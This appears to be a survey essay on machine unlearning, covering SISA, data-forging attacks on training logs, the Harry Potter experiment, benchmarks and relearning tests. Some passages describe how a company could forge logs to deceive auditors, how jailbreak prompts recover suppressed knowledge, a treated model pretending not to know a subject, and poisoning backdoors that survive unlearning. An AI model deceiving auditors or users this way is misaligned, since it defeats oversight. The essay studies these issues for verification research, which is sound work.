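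The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures for each of its 1,000 classes, so a model trained on one of 20 shards gets only about 64 per class. Averaging the models' confidence in each label, instead of counting votes, recovered some of the lost accuracy. Starting every shard from a model already trained on public pictures helped more. In a test with ten shards on a smaller collection, CIFAR-100, this cut the accuracy loss to about four points for the first guess and under one for the best five. But SISA doesn't cover the public pictures, so withdrawing one of them would require full retraining.

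A company that can predict who will withdraw their data can reduce retraining by grouping those people's data in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this with customers in three countries, one of which produced requests at ten times the rate of another. Grouping reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that people whom a model treats unfairly may be more likely to withdraw, and that grouping their data may make the model's predictions about them worse.

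Deleting a whole class of pictures is harder, because random sharding usually puts some of them in every shard. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) tests several variants of SISA for this purpose.

### Stable Diffusion without explicit pictures

Stability AI retrained on a much larger scale in November 2022, when it released version 2.0 of its image generator. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, it started with pictures that one of its teams had selected for visual quality from LAION-5B, a very large public collection of captioned pictures from the web. It removed adult content with an automatic filter and trained the models on the rest. The models also had a new text encoder, the component that turns a user's words into a form the image generator can use.

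Version 2.0 isn't the retraining reference for version 1 because it has a new encoder. The two versions differed in several ways, so comparing them wasn't enough to attribute a change in behaviour to the missing pictures.

Users soon found that the new version was worse at imitating particular artists, most famously the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, whose name had been a popular addition to prompts. The Decoder reports that some critics thought Stability AI had removed artists' works from the training data. But the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said it had not filtered out the artists, and Fortune (2022) attributed the change to the way the tool encodes and receives data. Presumably the new encoder connected Rutkowski's name less firmly with his style. If Mostaque was right, the new model had still learned from the pictures of artists who wanted them removed, but using those artists' names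 in prompts had less effect.

Some of the explicit pictures also soon returned to the training data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists less restrictive filtering, more data and more training among the changes in version 2.1, released that December. Users could also put back what the company had left out. Mostaque told critics that they could train the model further on explicit pictures, and Creative Bloq notes that other developers could release versions with added data.

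They didn't even need to do that, because version 1 was already public. Anyone who had downloaded it had a model that had learned from explicit pictures, and Stability AI couldn't get those copies back. Retraining makes a second model and leaves the first unchanged, so what the first had learned disappears only if somebody deletes every copy of it. A hospital that keeps its model on its own servers can do this easily, but a company that has published its model can't. Mostaque defended the filtering by saying that no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model trained on both explicit content and pictures of children. With version 2.0, the company stopped adding to that danger, but people who already had version 1 could do as much harm with it as before.

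### The same parameters from different data

Stable Diffusion's users drew the wrong conclusion about its training data from what it could no longer do. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that even an auditor with access to a model's parameters can't determine what data it was trained on, because different data can lead to the same parameters. Two of the researchers, Jia and Papernot, had also worked on SISA.

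Their argument depends on each training step averaging over a batch of examples. In a model with one parameter and batches of two, if one patient's record would raise the parameter by 3 and another's by 5, the step raises it by 4. Records that would raise it by 1 and by 7 produce the same step, so the parameter's new value doesn't reveal which pair the hospital used.

Suppose the hospital has to prove to a regulator that it retrained without a certain patient's record. It might hand over a log of the parameters before and after every step and the batch that produced each change. The regulator repeats the steps and checks that the results agree, allowing for small differences because computers don't reproduce such calculations perfectly. A dishonest hospital can take the log of its original training run and replace every batch that contains the patient's record with one that doesn't but has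 nearly the same effect. It leaves the parameters in the log unchanged. The regulator's check then confirms that training without the record could produce this model, although the hospital never retrained it.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they prove that large batches make it easier. Let $\bar g$ be the average change that a random batch of $b$ examples produces, $\mu$ the average over the whole population, and $\sigma^2$ a measure of how much single examples vary. For any distance $r$,

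$$\Pr\big[\lVert \bar g - \mu \rVert \ge r\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,r^2}$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.1, the average of a batch of 1,000 has at most a 10% chance of differing from the population average by 0.1 or more. For a batch of 100,000, the chance is at most 0.1%. Two large batches therefore tend to produce almost the same change, even if they share no examples.

They also tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. To forge a step that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches without the image and kept the one whose effect was closest to the original step's. With batches of 1,000, the resulting parameters were a distance of about a millionth from the originals. Even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the distance stayed below one ten-thousandth.

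Thudi and colleagues conclude that the same model can be both unlearned and not unlearned, and that definitions which compare parameters are therefore faulty. A company can claim only that it carried out a particular procedure, and it needs to let outsiders verify this.

Their argument is decisive against Cao and Yang's requirement that the treated system match some model that retraining could have produced. If the hospital can find a way its existing model could have been trained without the patient's data, it meets this requirement without changing the model.

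Exact unlearning is harder to satisfy because it concerns how often a procedure produces each model. A fair die and a loaded die can both land on six, but they differ in how often they land on each number. Models trained without the photograph of the bicycle mislabelled "violin" seldom call the bicycle a violin, so a procedure that leaves the model unchanged fails, even if some unlikely sequence of batches might have led to the same parameters without the photograph.

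Thudi and colleagues anticipate something like this reply. They suggest that the company could draw its batches so that the forged logs come up as often as the originals. But that would change the company's training procedure, which the retraining reference keeps fixed. Thudi and colleagues themselves want restrictions on training that would rule out such cases.

So forging doesn't show that deletion is incoherent. The hospital either retrained without the patient's data or it didn't, even if nobody can establish which from the finished model alone. The model can still provide evidence. For example, if it labels the bicycle a violin, the company probably hasn't deleted the photograph.

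### Catching a forged log

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues give conditions under which a training step cannot be forged, because no other batch could have produced it. An auditor can check these conditions quickly, and they held at every step the researchers sampled, including some that earlier methods would have classed as forgeable. In a talk about the research, Baluta presented such a test as a way for courts to settle whether a company had trained on an artist's work.

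The two groups disagree because Baluta and colleagues require the replacement batch to reproduce the step exactly, while Thudi and colleagues allow a small error. Baluta and colleagues found that small errors grow during training until the final models are noticeably different, which suggests that the run recorded in a forged log would have produced a different model.

A test that allows no error may reject a genuine log, because computers round their results and the order of an addition can therefore change the answer. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Software for neural networks often changes the order to suit the hardware. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, propose that the auditor should allow only as much error as repeating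 the genuine training steps produces. They measured this error for several kinds of network trained on tables, pictures and text. The errors of existing forgeries were too large, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor could easily detect them.

Better forgeries may be possible, because Suliman and colleagues show that for some networks, finding a perfect replacement batch amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most of these aren't usable data, because a forged picture must have brightness values between 0 and 255 and a proper label. They conjecture that finding a usable one would take an unrealistic amount of computation, even for simple models.

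This is fairly good news for a regulator who can demand the whole log, the training data and enough computing time to repeat some of the steps. It doesn't help a patient who can only send the model questions, or an auditor who has only the final parameters. Newer work tries to reduce how much a company has to reveal. *zkUnlearner* (2025), for example, uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. It is also meant to resist forging.

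Thudi and colleagues observe that, even with a perfect proof of computation, a company could find a forged batch first and then actually carry out the computation with it, so the auditor would also need some control over where the data came from. The auditor also couldn't tell from a genuine log of retraining whether the company had destroyed the old model. The company might publish the proof with the new model and keep using the old one.

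### Telling a treated model from a retrained one

Without a log, an auditor can still ask whether an unlearning method produces models that look like retrained ones. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) turn this question into a game between a challenger and an adversary, modelled on tests of encryption.

1. The challenger describes the training and unlearning procedures, and the adversary chooses a dataset.
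2. The challenger trains a model on the dataset and gives it to the adversary, who chooses a forget set.
3. The challenger makes two new models, one by applying the unlearning procedure to the original and one by retraining from scratch without the forget set.
4. The challenger presents the two in random order, and the adversary guesses which is which.

The unlearning procedure passes if no adversary with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. In one version of the game, the adversary gets the parameters of both models. In a weaker version, the adversary can only send them inputs.

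Brimhall and colleagues played the game against four approximate methods, using a standard network and 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. The first method trains the model to respond to the forget set as an untrained network would. The second reverses the parameter changes from every batch that contained a picture from the forget set. The third weakens the parameters that carry the most information about the forget set. The fourth adds random noise and has a mathematical guarantee similar to the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee.

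The adversary used two simple scores. The first estimates from a model's outputs whether it trained on the forgotten pictures. Most of the methods are designed to lower this score, and they often pushed it below that of a model that had never trained on the pictures. The second measures how far a model's outputs on slightly altered forgotten pictures differ from the original model's, and the treated models stayed much closer to the original than the retrained ones did. The adversary guessed right more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and did better as the sets grew. It was right every time when the forget set was an entire class, and also against the method with the guarantee when the forget set had 1,000 pictures, whatever the amount of noise.

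They also prove limits on what any method could achieve. If training involves chance and unlearning doesn't, the adversary can run the unlearning procedure on the original model and see which of the two models matches the result. This rules out many existing methods. A company could pass the weaker version by using differential privacy, but only with so much noise that the model would be no more useful than an untrained one. A few models pass easily. One simple classifier stores all its training examples and labels a new picture by looking up the most similar ones, so deleting an example gives exactly the model that would have existed without it.

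The game requires more than deletion, however. Brimhall and colleagues didn't test exact methods, but SISA would lose the version in which the adversary can inspect the parameters. After the patient in shard 7 withdraws, 19 of the hospital's 20 models stay the same, whereas retraining from scratch with new random starting values would produce 20 different models. An adversary who has the original system could immediately identify the SISA system by its 19 unchanged models, even though none of its 20 models has learned anything from the patient's record.

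Some of the adversary's success against the approximate methods may have the same cause. An altered model will usually resemble its original more than an independently trained one does, whether or not it retains anything about the forget set. That resemblance doesn't explain why the treated models looked unusually unfamiliar with the forgotten pictures. Such a model could reveal that a patient had asked the hospital to delete her record, even if it doesn't reveal what the record contained.

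The adversary could realistically have the original model whenever old copies survive, as they did with Stable Diffusion. Brimhall and colleagues cite work by Hu and others in which an attacker with both versions recovered deleted data by comparing them. An attacker could try to extract the data from the old model alone, but comparing it with the new one also reveals which data somebody wanted removed.

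## Removing a subject: the Harry Potter experiment

SISA, forged logs and the guessing game all start from a list of examples to delete. People who ask for unlearning often have no such list. They want to remove what a language model has learned about a person, a set of novels or a way of making a poison, and that information may have come from thousands of documents that nobody has catalogued.

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), both at Microsoft, describe an early attempt to make a language model forget the Harry Potter novels. Other researchers have since examined the attempt closely. The model was the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had released to the public. Training it had taken Meta more than 184,000 hours of processor time, while Eldan and Russinovich's treatment took about one hour.

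### Predicting the next word without the books

Eldan and Russinovich adopted the usual standard of success, which was to get the model Meta would have got by training on everything except the Harry Potter books. Retraining was too expensive, so they went through the books word by word, estimated what such a model would predict next, and trained Llama 2 to make those predictions instead.

Running the training in reverse, by penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, would have two problems. First, most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is Harry", penalising the last word mainly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. Second, penalising a word that does belong to the story may only replace it with another. Llama 2 gave almost all the probability after "Harry Potter's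 two best friends are" to Ron or Hermione, so making "Ron" less likely would just make "Hermione" more likely.

Their own method had five steps.

1. They trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books, together with some generated discussions of them. This reinforced model mentioned Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. It completed "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing in the prompt referred to the books.
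2. They had GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, pick out expressions peculiar to the books and suggest ordinary replacements. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch".
3. They put the replacements into the text and recorded the score that the original Llama 2 gave to each possible next word.
4. They lowered the scores of words that the reinforced model favoured, and took the word with the highest remaining score as the new label.
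5. They trained Llama 2 to give these new labels when it read the original, untranslated text. About 150 training steps were enough.

The fourth step uses the formula

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

where $v$ stands for a word's score and $\alpha$, which they set to 5, controls the size of the penalty. Suppose the text is "Harry Potter studies", and the original model, reading a translated version about someone called Jon, gives "magic" a score of 6 and "law" a score of 5. The reinforced model, reading the original sentence, gives them 8 and 4. The score for "magic" becomes $6 - 5 \times 2 = -4$. The score for "law" stays at 5, because the reinforced model didn't raise it. If no other word scores higher, Llama 2 then learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "law".

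Eldan and Russinovich considered renaming Harry inside the model, but a user could undo that by using the new name in the prompt and switching it back in the answer. They wanted to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", so they kept the old name in the input and trained the model to predict something ordinary after it. A sentence in which Harry gives his name would then have taught the model that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon, the replacement name. To avoid such inconsistencies, they left repeated names in the same passage out of the training.

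### What the scores showed

To measure the result, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and scored the model's completions for familiarity with the books. A name or detail found only in the books counted five times as much as a general theme such as wizardry. For 30 of these prompts, they also measured the probability the model gave to words specific to the books as the next word.

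| Measure | Before | After 120 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Probability given to words from the books | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| Probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" | 0.224 | 0.000 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions | 0.440 | 0.414 |

The treated model's score fell most on ARC-Challenge, out of seven standard tests of general ability. In the treated model's outputs, Harry Potter's two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon", and Harry himself was "a British actor, writer, and director".

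These answers don't meet the standard that Eldan and Russinovich had set, even though they look like success. A model trained on everything except the books would still have read film reviews, newspaper articles and the Wikipedia page, so it would know who Harry Potter is. Eldan and Russinovich noted that their method might remove more than the books, including what the model had learned from Wikipedia, and assumed that further training could restore this. They also found a few leaks. The treated model still named Hogwarts in a list of famous fictional schools, and it still gave "Mudblood" as the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents. They attributed these leaks to gaps in their forget set. By the retraining standard, however, the model should have kept this knowledge because, as they pointed out, nobody would need to read the books to have it.

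They had no retrained Llama 2 for comparison. They also trained a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on the books and then treated it. The original Phi-1.5, without the books, would have been close to a retrained model, but they report only that the results were similar to Llama 2's. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) instead compares treated models with ICLM-7B, a separate model that had not trained on the novels. As with the two versions of Stable Diffusion, some of the differences between these models may be unrelated to the missing data.

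### What later checks found

Eldan and Russinovich published the treated model and invited others to look for what they had missed. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. On their version of the familiarity test, the treated model scored 77% below the original. It still scored lower than the original when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, so the treatment had affected more than a few English phrases. Its score rose when they gave it the opening lines of the first book or a summary, or used prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

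They suspected that the familiarity test favored the method, because a model gets a high score by producing terms from the books, and the method trains it to avoid exactly those terms. So they asked trivia questions. The treated model did slightly better than the original on questions with short answers and almost as well on questions with two options.

Lynch and colleagues also tested the model with probes, simple classifiers used to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity while it processes a question. On easy questions, the probes worked as well on the treated model as on the original. The treatment had mostly stopped the model from writing about Harry Potter in the usual way, but much of the knowledge remained. Further training on passages from the books brought back more of it.

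Other checks gave similar results. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model that had seemingly unlearned Harry Potter readily gave facts about him when asked in Russian. This is compatible with the lower average score that Lynch and colleagues found for Russian, since a model can lose much of its fluency on a subject and still name J.K. Rowling. According to *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the treated model sometimes denied that Rowling wrote the series, or that the series existed, which a model never trained on the books would not be expected to do.

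Counting answers that don't mention Harry Potter as successes also rewards a model for pretending not to know the books. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) lists examples of "correct unlearning" on the same task, and in one of them the model writes that it blinks innocently and giggles, and claims never to have heard of a magical device for time travel. When Lynch and colleagues told the original Llama 2 to act as though it didn't know Harry Potter, its familiarity score fell, though not as far as the treated model's.

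### Where a subject ends

A better method might avoid some of these problems, but others came from the choice of target. Eldan and Russinovich couldn't see Llama 2's training data, so they couldn't find every page about Harry Potter that it was trained on. Their forget set consisted of the books, at 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a million tokens of discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries generated for the purpose. The generated text was presumably never in Llama 2's training data, and the set left out real articles and fan sites, many of which presumably were. It was therefore a sample of text on the subject and couldn't serve as a list of the sources Llama 2 had learned from.

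Even with the training data, someone would have to decide what belongs on the list. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives several examples of this choice. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Anyone who knows the tower's address can infer the forbidden fact from that statement, so the developer is in the same position as Ana outside the restaurant. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films based on them. A request to forget how to make bombs might cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well.

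Harry Potter is an easy case in some respects, because the books are full of invented names that a program can find and replace. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their method would work as well on textbooks and other non-fiction, which have fewer distinctive terms and often convey ideas that don't depend on particular words.

Removing one subject can also harm a model's performance on related subjects. Lynch and colleagues found that the treated model performed worse on English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films, although Eldan and Russinovich had seen little harm to its general abilities. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, explain how an average can hide such damage. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes of pictures into 20 groups of five related classes. If removing one class lowers accuracy on the other four in its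 group by 25 percentage points and leaves the other 95 unaffected, average accuracy over the 99 retained classes falls by only about one point. Cheng and colleagues therefore report results for closely related data separately.

### Two proposals for one word

Cheng and colleagues also note that "forgetting" can mean matching a retrained model or doing as badly as possible on the forget set, depending on the purpose. Two papers from 2026 try to end this sort of confusion by restricting the word "unlearning", but in opposite ways.

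Triantafillou and colleagues base their terms on the difference between training and learning. Untraining is data deletion, so the treated model should be indistinguishable from one that the training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ would produce from the data $D$ without the forget set $F$, written $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F)$. Unlearning removes a whole concept or behaviour, of which $F$ contains only some representative examples. Write $F_{\text{full}}$ for all the examples of that concept in the training data. The treated model should then be indistinguishable from

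$$\mathcal{A}(D \setminus F_{\text{full}}), \qquad F \subseteq F_{\text{full}}$$

The unlearning procedure receives only $F$, so it has to generalise from those examples to other examples of the concept, much as a learner does. If $F$ contains every example of the concept, the two goals coincide.

They illustrate the difference with a picture of a dataset of various shapes, including circles and a smaller number of stars. The original model classifies them all correctly. The forget set consists of two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the many that remain, but it gets the deleted star wrong, because too few other stars are left. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still gets the other shapes right.

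So the same forget set can call for very different changes. If it contains a few ordinary cat photographs, untraining should barely change the model, but unlearning should leave it unable to recognise cats. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that confusing these goals has misled researchers. They cite experiments by Goel and others on removing the effects of corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when the researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. This should be expected, because the methods were designed to remove the listed examples, not the corruption as a whole.

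They acknowledge two limits to their definition. First, a sample doesn't determine the concept it comes from. A few chapters of Harry Potter could equally represent Rowling's novels, children's fantasy or stories about boarding schools, and each would need a different $F_{\text{full}}$. Second, some capabilities may have no natural $F_{\text{full}}$. Their example is edge detection, the ability to find boundaries between regions of a picture. Almost any photograph could help teach it, so it isn't clear which ones a developer should leave out. They conclude that removing such capabilities may require a different definition, but they don't propose one.

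Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion. They would call a method suppression if it makes certain outputs less likely, obfuscation if it scrambles the model's internal response to a subject, editing if it replaces a fact with something else, and refusal if it trains a model to decline questions. They class the Harry Potter experiment as knowledge editing, while Triantafillou and colleagues list it under untraining. Each classification has some basis, because Eldan and Russinovich said they wanted to match a model trained without the books but taught their model different continuations.

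The choice of word matters less than whether knowledge removal, like data deletion, can have a retraining reference. Triantafillou and colleagues think it can. Yoon and colleagues think knowledge removal depends on a policy about what the model should and shouldn't do, which the training data can't settle. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because choosing which documents go in $F_{\text{full}}$ is a policy decision. Once a developer has decided whether "Stephen King" includes the films, training without the chosen documents would produce a definite model. But for edge detection, there may be no reasonable list of documents to choose.

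### Objections to changing the vocabulary

Some researchers already use the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", but Triantafillou and colleagues argue that new terms are still needed because nobody has defined these precisely, and they may refer either to what a developer gives a method or to what the method does. For example, if a developer gives a method three photographs and the resulting model can't recognise cats, it is unclear which term applies. They also argue that it isn't enough for each paper to state its own problem, because a shared vocabulary would make it easier to compare results and reuse methods. Yoon and colleagues are more willing to accept a qualified term such as "data unlearning", provided that it always implies a comparison with a retrained model.

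Yoon and colleagues also consider the view that a model has forgotten enough if it reliably refuses to answer. They agree that refusal is often enough if the only worry is what users might see. Refusal isn't enough if somebody has a right to have their data removed, or if further training could bring the knowledge back.

Others object that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model just to provide a standard. Yoon and colleagues answer that the cost doesn't change the goal. They say researchers who can't retrain should either name the best available substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the disputed data, or make a weaker claim.

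A more serious objection is that the retrained model may not be what anyone wants. It may make up an answer because it lacks the deleted evidence, or give the same answer as before because another document contained the same information. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but consider them ordinary consequences of deletion. If a company wants its model not to discuss Harry Potter, whatever else it was trained on, it wants a policy on outputs, and deleting the books is the wrong way to get one. This seems right, and it explains how Eldan and Russinovich's results could be impressive and still not achieve their stated goal.

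### Skills learned from deleted data

A forget set can also teach a model something much more general than its contents, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. They imagine a developer who trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions from another company's model, without that company's permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. If a test used only the problems from those solutions, a model that had learned to refuse those problems would pass, even if it still applied the same reasoning to others.

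Suppose the model solved 70% of new problems after training on the solutions, and a model retrained without them solves 50%. The treated model should then solve about 50%. If it refuses the old problems but still solves 70% of the new ones, it has kept the benefit of the unauthorised data. If it solves only 20%, it has lost skill that it would have had without that data. If the developer had also trained on similar solutions that it was allowed to use, the retrained model might solve 70% as well, and then the treated model should keep its skill.

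Yoon and colleagues admit that this conclusion may be unwelcome, because developers usually want to delete data without losing the abilities it produced. But a method that preserves an ability that came only from the forget set has not removed that data's effect. They therefore want researchers to test models after unlearning, using new tasks that require the same skill.

Attackers rely on derived capabilities when they poison a model's training data. The planted examples might make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and the model can do this without reproducing any of them. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and others in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour, even though the forget set contained all the poisoned examples.

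Mathematical reasoning is at least as general as edge detection, but this case has a definite answer because the request specifies the data. The treated model should be able to do whatever a model retrained without the listed solutions can do, so nobody has to define the limits of mathematical reasoning. A request to remove mathematical reasoning itself, whatever its source, would face the same difficulty as a request to remove edge detection.

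### What the benchmarks count as success

Researchers usually compare unlearning methods on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Yoon and colleagues point out that the most popular benchmarks have different standards for what a model should resemble after unlearning.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Main evidence of success | Comparison with a retrained model |
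|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Similar probabilities for right and wrong answers | Yes |
| MUSE | The content of specified texts | Little overlap with the texts or the correct answers, and no sign that the model trained on them | Only when testing for signs of training |
| RWKU | Knowledge about the real world | Failure to answer, even under adversarial prompts | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyber security | Low accuracy on test questions | No |

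In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem of hidden sources by inventing 200 authors and writing 20 questions and answers about each. A model can learn about these authors only from this material, so a developer can train it on all 200, then produce a retraining reference with little compute by repeating that training without the authors to be forgotten. The forget set contains 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. None of the unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective.

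A later method did much better on the smallest forget set. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a score of 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to the retrained model. However, that set has only two authors and 40 questions, and the score comes from a statistical test for differences between the models' answers. With so few questions, such a test could easily miss a small difference.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. But Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used TOFU's questions without the retrained model and counted failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting. A model that refuses every question does well on that measure, while a retrained model might do worse because it sometimes guesses correctly or uses some of the words in the right answer.

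They make a similar complaint about two of MUSE's tests, where less overlap counts as better. The complaint is weaker there than it might seem, because *MUSE* (2024) tells its question-writing program to avoid questions that common knowledge could answer. If only the deleted text contains the answer, a retrained model should usually fail too. It would still produce some overlapping words by chance, so a score of zero could mean the treatment had gone too far.

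WMDP has no such standard, because it tests for dangerous knowledge whatever its source. Researchers usually pair it with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to check that the model hasn't lost other knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds questions on harmless material close to the forbidden subject, and also reports the highest accuracy achieved with any of several adversarial prompts. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests alone can miss both excessive forgetting and the effects of training a model to refuse, and recommends adding questions that the model answers in its own words.

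### Removal and suppression

A low score on WMDP could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer outputs it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs are different goals, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. The paper describes five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

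1. Suppressing outputs doesn't remove training data. If a law requires a company to remove someone's record from a model, a filter on the answers probably won't comply.
2. Removing training data doesn't reliably suppress outputs. A model may produce a deleted telephone number because it has learned what telephone numbers look like.
3. A model is different from its outputs. If a user supplies a patient's age and address, the model may infer her illness from what it learned about similar people, even without her record.
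4. Outputs are different from the uses people make of them. Someone who already has most of a recipe for a toxic substance may need only one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction.
5. Both removal and suppression can affect information that nobody meant to touch.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the second mismatch with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but did include people's own photographs, some of them apparently taken at Disney parks. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse on request. In this respect, it is like a model retrained without Disney's pictures, so even perfect deletion might not give Disney what it wanted.

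The developers could also leave out the holiday photographs, but then they would have to decide what else to exclude. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a list of material to exclude for Spiderman should cover people in Halloween costumes. A short list may leave enough for the model to reconstruct him. Excluding comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might prevent this, but it would remove far more than anyone had asked for.

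They explain the difficulty by distinguishing observed information, which appears in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from it. If one document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may work out that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though neither document says so. A developer can delete a document, but when a conclusion depends on many documents, there may be no single document to delete. General concepts and skills also combine information from many documents, in more complicated ways.

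Suppression can deal with latent information because it works on the outputs, wherever they come from. But the system has to keep some of the information it suppresses. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise him, and its developers will probably have trained it on pictures of him. Even if they removed every trace of Spiderman from the image generator, the system as a whole would still contain the information needed to identify him.

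## Testing whether information is gone

A filter on a model's answers is plainly suppression, but suppression is harder to recognise when a developer has altered the model's parameters. If a treated model no longer gives the founding year of the World Health Organization, asking more questions can't prove that the year is gone, because a wording nobody has tried might still produce it. Researchers therefore often use a relearning test, in which they train the treated model a little further and check whether the missing knowledge comes back.

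### What the test needs

The result means little without two precautions. The new training data must not contain the missing fact or anything that implies it, or the model may learn the fact from that data. The researchers also need to give exactly the same further training to a model that never had the fact, to measure how much a model learns from the new data alone.

Suppose a treated model answers 30% of the questions on a removed subject correctly, and 70% after further training. If the same training takes a model that never learned the subject from 30% to 65%, the new data account for nearly all of the gain. If it takes that model only from 30% to 33%, the new data account for almost none of the gain, and most of the recovered answers must have come from the treated model's own parameters. *SHRED* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, training both the treated model and a model that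 never had the deleted text on the same 40 examples.

Some studies instead count the training steps a model needs to regain the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that such a count has no reliable baseline, so 50 steps could mean either that the knowledge was hidden or that the model learned it again. Ebbinghaus's savings measure likewise needs a new list of syllables as a baseline. Comparisons can also mislead when models start at different levels of accuracy, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at stages where their models are about equally accurate on the removed facts, then measures each model's accuracy after further training.

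Interest in relearning tests grew partly out of benchmarks of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, but researchers can test the same inference with harmless material, such as dates, facts about invented people and pictures of aeroplanes.

### Years and birthdays

Deeb and Roger start from a definition of removal for a single fact. If the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948, training would have produced a slightly different model. The fact is gone if the treatment erases that difference, so that the treated parameters would be the same either way, apart from chance. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained parameters and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning procedure, they require

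$$I(\mathcal{U}(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This gives knowledge removal a definite target without a list of the documents that taught the fact. It works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, and it leaves open what the model should keep. A blank model would satisfy it.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a relearning test to estimate how much information remains. One dataset pairs major events of the twentieth century with the years in which they happened. Deeb and Roger applied several unlearning methods to Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to make it forget all the events. Then they retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Knowing the year of one event is little help in working out the year of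 another, so a model that gets most of the 157 right must still have had information about them in its parameters after unlearning.

One method, gradient difference, lowers the probability of the unwanted text while continuing ordinary training on other text. Another, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever it reads the unwanted text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. To compare them, Deeb and Roger calculate

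$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the treated model after further training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

on the facts they held back. For knowledge from Llama 3's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, when the treatment had cost no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on other material. Stronger treatment didn't solve the problem. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the other material fell to 25%, most of the years came back.

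The recovery rate makes the methods look slightly worse than they are because it counts correct guesses. The questions have four options, so a model without the information would get about 25% right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the treated model scored about 70%. It would then have regained about 45 of the 55 percentage points by which the original beat guessing, or about 82%.

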